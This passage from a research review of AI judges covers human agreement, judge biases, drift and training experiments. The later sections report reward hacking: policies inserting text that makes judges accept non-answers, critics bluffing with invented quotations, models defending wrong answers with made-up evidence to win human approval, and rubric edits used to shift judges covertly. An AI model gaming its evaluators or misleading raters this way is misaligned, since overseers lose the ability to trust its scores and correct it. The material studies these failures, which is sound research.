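On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Norman and colleagues emphasize this gap and attribute it to chance, but chance can't account for all of it. With three equally likely verdicts (A, B or tie), 85% agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap seems to come from ties, which the raw figure excludes and kappa appears to include.

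On that reading, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% raw agreement with ties counted. In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time on the first question and 67% on the follow-up. Agreement has barely risen in three years even though the models have improved, probably because people's disagreement with each other limits how well a judge can predict one person's vote.

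AI judges have room to improve on JudgeBench because its answers are right or wrong. Among OpenAI's models, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.61 for GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench, but only from 0.45 to 0.46 on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A judge that predicts which answer people will like may be poor at spotting wrong answers.

These figures may understate what the newer models can do, because Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could to keep the comparison even.

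### Which biases have shrunk

Position bias has fallen in the best judges. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. When the verdicts differed, it was usually because the judge preferred whichever answer came first. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro now change 2% to 4% of their verdicts on MT-Bench and JudgeBench when the order is swapped. The pairs in these two benchmarks were easier to tell apart than the near-identical ones of 2023, so the improvement is probably smaller than it looks.

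AI judges are still inconsistent on harder pairs of answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges without human labels by checking whether their preferences were consistent. When all the answers to a question came from one model, even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of cases. The same situation arises in reinforcement learning, where the judge compares several attempts by the same policy. Having the judge write its own rubric first reduced inconsistency related to answer order by 16%.

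GPT-5.4 had more position bias than GPT-4o, so newer models are not always less biased. Bias also differed within a generation. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 12.5 points of position bias, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.2.

Running a judge several times won't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same result every time. Of the judges Norman and colleagues checked, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992 out of 1, and also the worst position bias. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found the same pattern of consistent but unreliable judging in scores for single answers. Two small open-weight judges gave identical scores on all three runs for 92% and 97% of answers, but their scores correlated only 0.34 and 0.28 with the average human score. The scores of the nine people in that study correlated 0.97 with each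 other.

Length bias has also shrunk, at least for ordinary text comparisons. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded answers by repeating a list in different words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. In the 2026 evaluation, the correlation between extra length and winning was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues used a single set of instructions and warn against concluding that the bias is gone.

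Length bias persists in judges that assess images as well as text. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) describes a padding test in which such judges had to choose between an answer and a wordier one with the same meaning. The judges were more vulnerable to length than to position. This test measures length bias more directly than a correlation across natural answers does, because only the wording changes.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs, shows no comparable sign of improvement. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's won 25% more often when Claude-v1 was the judge, but they had too little data to call this a bias. Norman and colleagues didn't test for self-preference. In 2026, the *MM-JudgeBias* experiments found that judges tended to give their own answers higher scores.

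AI judges can also share a bias that swapping the order of answers or adding judges to a panel would not catch or remove. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges and people rated the same samples of models' behavior. The judges' ratings tended to match what each model had reported about itself, but the human ratings did not. The judges' verbosity ratings also tracked response length more closely, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people.

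### Everyday chat and expert work

A task that requires expertise can still be easy to judge. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the rubrics cover things a qualified person can simply check, such as a computed value or a required field. Three experts agreed unanimously on 99.7% of the criteria. The AI judge agreed with the experts 96.2% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. These rates are close, but the judge disagreed with an expert about 19 times as often as another expert did.

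Agreement is lower when the question is which piece of work is better. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers work products from many occupations, and experts took over an hour on average to make each comparison. OpenAI trained an automated grader that agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If guessing would match an expert half the time, the grader does 16 points better than chance and a second expert does 21 points better. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the grader's developers don't consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

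*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compares an AI judge's grades on business school cases with those of human graders. The AI's score fell within ten points of a human grader's 40% of the time, while two human graders came that close to each other 46.7% of the time. When the graders later reviewed the AI's grading, they rated 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable. As on MT-Bench, people approved of verdicts they hadn't reached themselves, so asking experts whether a judge's grades look reasonable gives a much more favorable result than having them grade independently.

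The broadest comparison of tasks is *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), which tested 11 models on 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items. GPT-4o came close to the human level at spotting factual errors in summaries, with a kappa of 0.72 compared with 0.74 for humans. On one set of chatbot conversations, it scored 0.05 compared with 0.58 for humans. Every model's graded ratings correlated better with those of non-experts than with those of experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features that LLMs also pick up, but they call this speculation.

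Agreement on clinical ratings was among the lowest in that comparison. On a medical safety dataset, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.01, and no model did meaningfully better. This is partly because many models refused to give a verdict and explained themselves instead. The researchers replaced the missing verdicts with random ones, which pushes kappa toward zero. They had no figure for agreement between people on this dataset, and the models are now two years old, so the result is weak evidence about current judges.

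Better clinical evidence is expensive, with an oncologist's labels costing up to $500 an hour according to *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's method, experts label only a small set of items, chosen so that the judge agrees with other AI models about as much on that set as on the full dataset. Across medical and non-medical datasets, this reduced by about a third the number of labels needed to estimate a judge's agreement with people. The method works only to the extent that agreement among AI models predicts agreement with people.

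### Why a judge can agree with experts more than they agree with each other

In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 questions from their own careers, such as how to handle a German company's works council. Six leading models answered, and two experts graded every answer with a general rubric, a checklist and a ranking. The work took more than 4,000 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro then did the same grading as an AI judge.

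The study compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.34 between two experts and 0.47 between the judge and a single expert. Ignoring ties, this means that two experts ordered about 67% of pairs the same way, and the judge and an expert about 74%. On the checklist, the figures were 0.43 for two experts and 0.51 for the judge and an expert.

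An AI judge can agree with experts more than they agree with each other without being a better expert. Suppose each expert's scores correlate 0.6 with a view that the whole profession shares, and the rest of each expert's scoring is independent. Two experts' scores would then correlate 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other. A judge that reproduced only the shared view would correlate 0.6 with each expert, but it would miss everything that only one expert noticed, including a legal problem the others had overlooked.

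The same thing may explain a result from German tax law in *SteuerLLM* (2026). Three graders with a tax law background gave identical scores to only 3 of 20 statements, yet an AI judge's scores correlated with the average human score (tau = 0.72).

Arnal and colleagues report that an AI judge put six models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the differences between them. On a scale of 1 to 5, the experts' average rubric scores ran from 3.04 for the weakest model to 4.14 for the strongest, while the judge's ran from 2.72 to 4.54. Someone could use the judge's ranking to choose a model, but if they used its rubric scores to decide whether the best model is good enough, they would overestimate that model unless they corrected the average with human labels as described above. The experiment covered only one judge, so other judges may not exaggerate in the same way.

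| Task | Measure | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, everyday chat with ties | Agreement | 66% | 63% |
| *MKA*, factual checks | Agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *GDPval*, work products | Agreement | 66% | 71% |
| Business school cases | Scores within ten points | 40% | 46.7% |
| *EuroExec*, ranking | Kendall's tau | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| *EuroExec*, checklist | Kendall's tau | 0.51 | 0.43 |
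| Bavaresco and colleagues, medical safety | Kappa | 0.01 | not reported |

In this table, agreement depends more on whether the criteria can be checked than on the professional setting. Both experts and judges agree almost completely on checkable facts, but experts assessing overall quality disagree roughly as much as graduate students comparing chatbots.

### What a judge should match when people disagree

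Most agreement studies combine several people's ratings into one label before training or testing the judge. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, for example, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained judges on the rounded average of three ratings. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 produce a target of 3, and so do ratings of 1, 3 and 5. A judge that answers 3 is therefore scored as fully correct in both cases, even though in the second case one person found the reply unacceptable and another saw nothing wrong with it.

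Some disagreement comes from people's mistakes, especially on long answers, rather than from minority views. It is right to average this noise away. When Feng, Wang and colleagues gave people the same consistency test as the AI judges, people contradicted themselves on about a third of the pairs in complex tasks, preferring A one time and B the next.

Disagreement can also come from vague criteria. In *EuroExec*, two experts' scores for the same answer correlated 0.29 on the general rubric and 0.52 on the checklist, which spelled out what a good answer should contain. Raters also differ in strictness. The ten strictest and the ten most lenient experts gave very different pass rates but ranked the models almost identically.

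When people still disagree after clear criteria and a second look, the cause is often a difference in values or experience. The study by Bavaresco and colleagues included DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. One person's verdict agreed with the group's with a kappa of only 0.27. GPT-4o's kappa was −0.24, meaning it disagreed with the majority more often than expected by chance.

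Suppose 70 of 100 people find a joke acceptable and 30 find it demeaning. A judge that answers "acceptable" matches the majority label but has only a 70% chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen person. If most of the 30 belong to the group the joke is about, majority labels will leave out the same people's views on every similar item. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people won't change this, and a judge that agrees more often with the majority labels will leave out those views more consistently.

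A judge could instead try to predict the 70-30 split. The panel of 32 judges discussed earlier did this about as well as two to four randomly chosen people. A predicted split is useful for measuring how an audience would react, but someone still has to decide whether objections from 30% of people are enough to stop the joke from being published. Using a majority label implicitly sets that threshold at half.

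### Judge drift

Agreement between a judge and people can also fall over time. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use the term judge drift for a fixed judge's loss of agreement with people as the cases or the evaluation policy change. This can happen when a shop's chatbot starts handling refunds as well as product questions, or when the company decides that using a customer's purchase history is now intrusive.

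Kleinkop and colleagues simulated this with replies from an online shop's chatbot, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4, each scored streams of 500 replies. At six points, an automated process compared the judge's scores with the human ones and rewrote the judge's instructions to bring the two closer. After reply 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores.

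These are the average errors on the 1-to-5 scale in one type of stream, for three of the tuning methods:

| Judge | Before the change | Right after | After the next tuning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, rubric rewriting | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, rubric rewriting | 0.34 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, added rules and examples | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

All three tuned judges got much worse when the cases changed, then partly recovered. Kleinkop and colleagues report improvements over an untuned judge, from which that judge's error can be roughly calculated. For Gemma 4, its error stayed near 0.9 after the change. For GPT-5.4-nano, it fell from somewhat above 0.8 to about 0.6, so the new cases happened to suit the original instructions better. The drift in this experiment therefore came from the tuning, which had specialized the judges in the old cases.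 Right after the change, the two with rewritten rubrics did worse than the untuned judge.

Tuning still helped over the whole stream, and it helped more when the system responded quickly to errors. When the system rewrote GPT-5.4-nano's rubric as soon as recent errors passed a threshold, its overall error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. But the system could detect those errors only because it received an accurate human score for every reply immediately. A company that stopped collecting human ratings after launch could not detect errors this way, and real feedback is usually late, sparse and noisy.

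A new judge model can cause the same problem even if the cases and the policy stay the same. Janusko and colleagues give this as one reason a judge needs maintenance. Norman and colleagues add that providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it.

### Rubric edits that shift preferences

The wording of a judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. When Janusko and colleagues gave Qwen 3.5 9B a short toxicity rubric, its alpha with human ratings was −0.40. With the full guidelines the human raters had used, it was 0.76. Llama 3.1 8B's alpha rose from −0.54 to 0.64, partly because the model had reversed the scale under the short rubric. The full guidelines didn't consistently improve agreement on bias or personalization.

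Any test against human labels would reveal a change that large, but some rubric edits can go undetected. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found natural-looking edits that preserved the judge's agreement with people on the benchmark used to approve the rubric, but moved its preferences away from people's on other kinds of conversation. On those conversations, accuracy fell by up to 9.5% for judgments of helpfulness and up to 27.9% for harmlessness.

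Ding and colleagues were looking for such edits, so their figures show how bad the effect can get, not how often it happens by accident. Still, teams routinely revise rubrics, and many would accept a revision that reads well and keeps the benchmark score. Adding worked examples, using several judges and checking against more than one benchmark all reduced the shift but didn't remove it.

When the researchers used the altered judge's verdicts as preference labels, the models trained on them also picked up the shift, in some cases on topics the edits hadn't targeted. Restoring the old rubric would fix the judge but not the models already trained on its verdicts.

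## Training experiments: what happens when a model is optimized for a judge's approval

Agreement studies test a judge on answers that already exist. Training a model to win the judge's approval changes the answers the model gives, so a judging mistake that was rare in the test can become common.

### Why selecting for a score also selects for its errors

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

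judge score = true quality + judge bias + noise.

Bias means errors that depend on the answer, such as extra points for length, and noise means errors that would change if the judge graded the same answer again.

The simplest way to optimize for a score is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. Suppose quality, bias and noise vary independently from answer to answer, following bell curves with standard deviations of 6, 3 and 2 points. The score then has a standard deviation of √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7 points. With 16 candidates, the winner scores about 12.4 points above average. Real quality accounts for 36/49 of that lead, or 9.1 points. Bias adds 2.3 points and noise adds 1.0, so the judge overrates the winner by 3.3 points.

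Some biases do no harm. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n picks the same answer.

In the bell-curve example, true quality keeps rising as the number of candidates grows. But it can fall if the judge greatly overrates a few answers. Suppose the quality of ordinary answers is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the judge scores them perfectly, but one answer in 100 is worthless and contains a trick that earns it a score of 100.

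| Candidates per question | Judge's score for the chosen answer | True quality of the chosen answer | Chosen answers that use the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 1% |
| 4 | 80.8 | 76.8 | 4% |
| 10 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 10% |
| 32 | 97.8 | 70.3 | 28% |
| 100 | 99.6 | 36.2 | 63% |

Selecting the answer the judge scores highest improves quality with up to about ten candidates. With more candidates, the judge's score keeps rising while quality falls, which is overoptimization. This judge is exactly right about 99% of the answers the model writes, so it would look excellent in an agreement study.

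Reinforcement learning can do more damage than best-of-n sampling because it also makes the model produce more answers that exploit the judge. Researchers call such exploitation reward hacking, whether quality falls or just fails to improve.

Hacking doesn't require any change to the model's weights. Wahi describes a production system in which an automated process kept rewriting a model's instructions to raise a judge's scores. One rewrite told the model to use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of the model's explanations that passed the judge's check rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

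Wang, Hao and colleagues tested the equation by deliberately adding a bias. One judge scored answers normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had one of these features: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, or a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four bonuses on an instruction-following dataset and a medical one. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and its score without the bonus leveled off or fell. In the other two, it never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

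Exploitation tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers. On the instruction-following data, good answers were slightly more likely than bad ones to contain the rewarded words, and exploitation began around step 116. Self-praise was less common in good answers, and exploitation began around step 478. Biases toward features that naturally accompany good work are therefore the most dangerous, since ordinary improvement also makes those features more common.

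Adding a bonus for self-praise could lower a model's score by more than training without the bonus raised it. On the medical benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it.

### Early results on reward models and AI feedback

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton systematically measured overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having humans judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the gold judge. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and optimized policies against these smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the score from the reward model used in training kept rising. Many later experiments use the same design.

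Lee, Phatale and colleagues published the first direct comparison of RLAIF and RLHF in 2023. They trained summarization and conversation models on either an LLM's preferences or human ones, and people rated the results about equally good. This was encouraging evidence that AI labels could replace human ones for a moderate amount of training, but the study didn't test what would happen if training continued.

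### Medical and scientific answers trained on rubrics

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how quality changes as a model is trained against an LLM judge. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, and each question had its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini checked the answer against every criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

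In each training step, the policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and the update favored those that scored above the group's average. Many of the experiments that follow use this method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the policy on two benchmarks it hadn't trained on, HealthBench-Hard (1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians) and ResearchQA (368 scientific questions). GPT-4o-mini and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the answers. Sonnet cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which made it too expensive to grade every answer during training.

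On medical questions, both judges' scores for the 8B model rose at first. The gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had declined by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising, to 72%. The gap between the two judges grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%.

The late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. These add little content but satisfy general criteria, such as being well organized, that appear in many rubrics. On the science questions, every late answer reached the length limit. Almost all of the training judge's mistakes favored the policy. It rejected at most 3.1% of the criteria that the gold judge accepted.

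The gold judge, Sonnet, could have been the one that was wrong. A fixed bias can't explain why its scores fell as the other judge's rose, because such a bias would have shifted all its scores by the same amount. But Sonnet's errors might have changed along with the answers, and Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison alone can't exclude this. The template-like answers support their explanation.

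### Changing the rubric at every step

The remedy tested, rubric dropout, leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria each time the system computes a reward. The system scores all 16 answers to a question on the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable, and it makes a new random selection at the next step. The change takes one line of code and no additional calls to the judge.

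These are the gold scores for the 8B model, with the later figures averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, later | Science, peak | Science, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The largest gains over ordinary training were 3 points on medical questions, with the 4B model, and 7 points on science, with the 8B model. Most of the benefit came after scores peaked. On science, the 8B model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

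A small example shows why dropout slows the decline without ending it. Suppose one answer earns 4 points by using a template to satisfy a single criterion worth 4, and another earns 4 by meeting four criteria worth 1 each. If the system drops each criterion half the time, both answers average 2 points. But the template answer's reward is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the other answer's reward has a standard deviation of 1.

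If f is the share of criteria dropped, an answer's average lead over its group is (1 − f) times its lead on the full rubric. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, which cancels this factor, so on average training still pushes the policy toward whatever the judge overrates. The push is noisier for shortcuts that depend on one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues' intuition, which they haven't proved, is that this noise slows the policy down. Dropout would do little against a shortcut that satisfies many criteria at once, or a judge that misreads most of them.

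Rubrics also contain redundant criteria. If two criteria test for the same thing, dropping each independently half the time removes both only a quarter of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together removes both half the time, and this improved the gold score further. By contrast, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers led to a later medical score of 27.0%, below ordinary training, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

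Each condition had one run, so small differences between settings mean little. But the gap between ordinary training and dropout persisted when the researchers extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the data.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a judge's agreement with a gold judge doesn't predict how well it holds up when used to train another model. Developers therefore can't rely on that agreement to test a judge before training. The team, at Meta and Yale, used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges scored immediately, and others reasoned first.

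The researchers then used each judge to train policies for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score the results on 1,000 new prompts. Agreement in this table is Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100, on a fixed set of answers:

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Exploited the judge |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Exploited the judge |
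| 4B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Very high scores |
| 8B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Very high scores |
| 4B, reasoning but trained only on the gold judge's scores | 85.1 | Exploited the judge |
| 8B, reasoning but trained only on the gold judge's scores | 86.0 | Exploited the judge |

The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, but only the policies trained with the 4B judge kept improving on the gold judge's scores. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement with the gold judge, yet had opposite results. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the exploitation, but none prevented it. A penalty for drifting from the original model, the standard safeguard in RLHF, also failed to prevent it.

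Liu and colleagues read the outputs behind the high scores and found that a policy had learned to win approval without doing what the user asked. The 100 outputs they inspected consistently included text that led the judge to accept a non-answer as the right response. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against such answers, but it still accepted them.

The approach also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. The policy, a version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the hard-prompts section, but a version trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs reached 86.2%.

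Reasoning made the training judge imitate the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, more closely, including its weaknesses. The high gold scores are evidence that the policy satisfied gpt-oss-120b. Someone who looked only at those scores would have concluded that the training had worked.

The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table but still failed when used for training, so a judge's agreement on a fixed set of answers doesn't predict whether it is safe to train against.

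Agreement is more informative when someone keeps measuring it on the policy's latest answers. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, derive an approximation for a single training step:

change in true quality ≈ η × average of (true quality × judge's advantage),

where η is the size of the step and the judge's advantage is how far it scores an answer above the average for that prompt. If true quality and the judge's advantage rise and fall together on the current answers, a small step should help. In their experiments this correlation fell during training, and quality sometimes declined while the correlation was still positive. It was still a useful way to choose between judges built by similar methods. Estimating it reliably took about 1,000 expert-graded answers.

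### What sets the pace of exploitation

Developers may have to train new models with judges weaker than the policy, so it matters whether the speed of reward hacking depends on the judge's own ability or on the gap in ability between judge and policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the policy. This suggests that hacking should take longer to appear when the judge is further ahead of the policy.

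*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested that prediction on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against various judges, in 12 combinations. The judges saw each problem and proposed solution but not the correct answer, which Wang used to check the results.

These are four of the judges for the 0.5B policy, with results on 200 new problems before training and after 150 steps:

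| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Acceptance rose under all four judges, but accuracy didn't. Many of the wrong answers were fluent solutions with one bad step, such as a faulty sum at the end. When Wang rewarded the 1.5B policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy on 500 problems rose by 5.4 points, so the judge's verdicts had held that policy back. The smaller policy made no clear progress even when rewarded for correct answers, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge is less informative.

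Wang measured how much training the policy had raised the judge's false approval rate, as a share of the largest possible rise. The measure was 0% at the start and would reach 100% if the judge accepted every wrong answer. The 3B judge was further ahead of the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B policy. If that lead determined how quickly false approvals rose, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to reach 50%, but it took about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge.

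Policies tended to exploit a judge less deeply if it was initially better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones (the correlation across the 12 combinations was −0.69). A judge's size was a poor guide to this ability. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the eventual level of exploitation ranged from 37% to 85%.

The experiment doesn't settle what determines how quickly a policy exploits its judge. Twelve combinations are too few to statistically separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap between judge and policy, and only one judge was smaller than its policy. That judge was about as good at the problems as the policy, so it doesn't represent a weak supervisor of a much stronger system. Kenton and colleagues found that weakening a judge led to faster exploitation, but this changed both the judge's ability and the gap.

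Wang's measurements also show why best-of-n is a mild test of a judge. By the 30% mark, the average of log(π/π₀), the measure of drift that the RLHF penalty limits, had reached 5.0 to 7.3 under the 3B judge and 13.5 to 15.8 under the 7B judge. Under best-of-n, this average can't exceed log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 candidates, and reaching 5 would take about 400 candidates. A judge that is good at picking the best of 16 answers may therefore never have been tested on the kind of answer that training produces.

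### Updating the judge and adding a critic

One response to a failing judge is to stop training, get new expert feedback and update the judge. Ye and Benton tested this by training Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write research plans. Stronger Claude models stood in for the human experts. The researchers first trained each model directly on these stand-ins' scores to find out how much improvement was possible.

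The story writer achieved 8% of the possible improvement and the planner 39% when trained against a fixed judge no stronger than the model being trained, even though the researchers picked a checkpoint from before the decline. Rewriting the judge's instructions after new feedback raised the story writer's share to 35%, but the planner did no better than with the fixed judge. Retraining the judge on the experts' written critiques recovered all of the possible improvement, using a tenth of the expert reviews for the planner and a third for the story writer.

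When the judge learned only from the experts' numerical scores, without their critiques, the policy began to exploit it again within 200 steps of every update. But the remaining reviews still take a lot of work. The lighter version for research plans started with 3,000 expert critiques and added 1,500 at each update, and a person would need to write each one.

In debate training, the policy itself helps the judge. In the version Kenton and colleagues tested at Google DeepMind, a generator solves a math problem and a critic argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times. If six votes favor the generator, the generator earns a reward of 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The researchers trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model in both roles and kept the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fixed.

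Without a critic, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell as its reward rose. Well before the halfway point of training, about 90% of its solutions contained text designed to influence the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

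The stability is more valuable than the two extra points because most tasks that need an AI judge have no answer key to show when to stop training.

In debate, the critic can also exploit the judge, because it too is trained to win the judge's approval. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer fixed this, but it also cut off explanations that might have helped. The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward was only for defeating them, and late in training the critic rarely conceded.

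With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply improved the judge's accuracy and brought the policy's performance close to its level with the normal judge. Some alternatives that required fewer resources failed; for example, when the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, the policy exploited the judge faster.

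*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls earlier findings on debate uneven. As Kenton and colleagues summarize that study, debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also cite a similar training experiment in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Their own positive result comes from mathematics, where a false objection can at least be refuted. Nobody knows yet whether that result would carry over to advice or policy analysis, where a persuasive argument is harder to tell from a sound one.

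### Training models to convince people

Very few of these experiments show how people would have judged the outputs. In the rubric experiment, the study at Meta and Yale, and the work on updating judges, the gold verdicts came from another language model. In the math experiments they came from answer keys, which show that quality did not improve but don't show whether a person would have noticed.

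The medical model's peak near step 240 is therefore based on Claude Sonnet's scores, and physicians might have put it earlier or later. People can also catch what a gold judge misses. Liu and colleagues did so by reading the outputs, which was easy because the answers plainly didn't do the task. It is harder to tell whether training also produces errors that people miss. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) expect it to. They say RLHF can teach a model to sound authoritative because raters tended to approve of that.

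Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with one of two reward models, based either on human verdicts about similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for each one that passed the two easiest tests, a rule that imitated how people check code.

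They then recruited 35 people from the freelancing site Upwork for the stories and 10 students with programming experience for the code. Raters had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF. Each comparison covered 250 questions.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
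|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models became barely more correct. After RLHF, the question-answering models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the errors people usually look for. This code could pass the raters' own tests while failing the full set.

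In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found problems that cast doubt on how much of this effect ordinary RLHF would cause. The training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the story. One of the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

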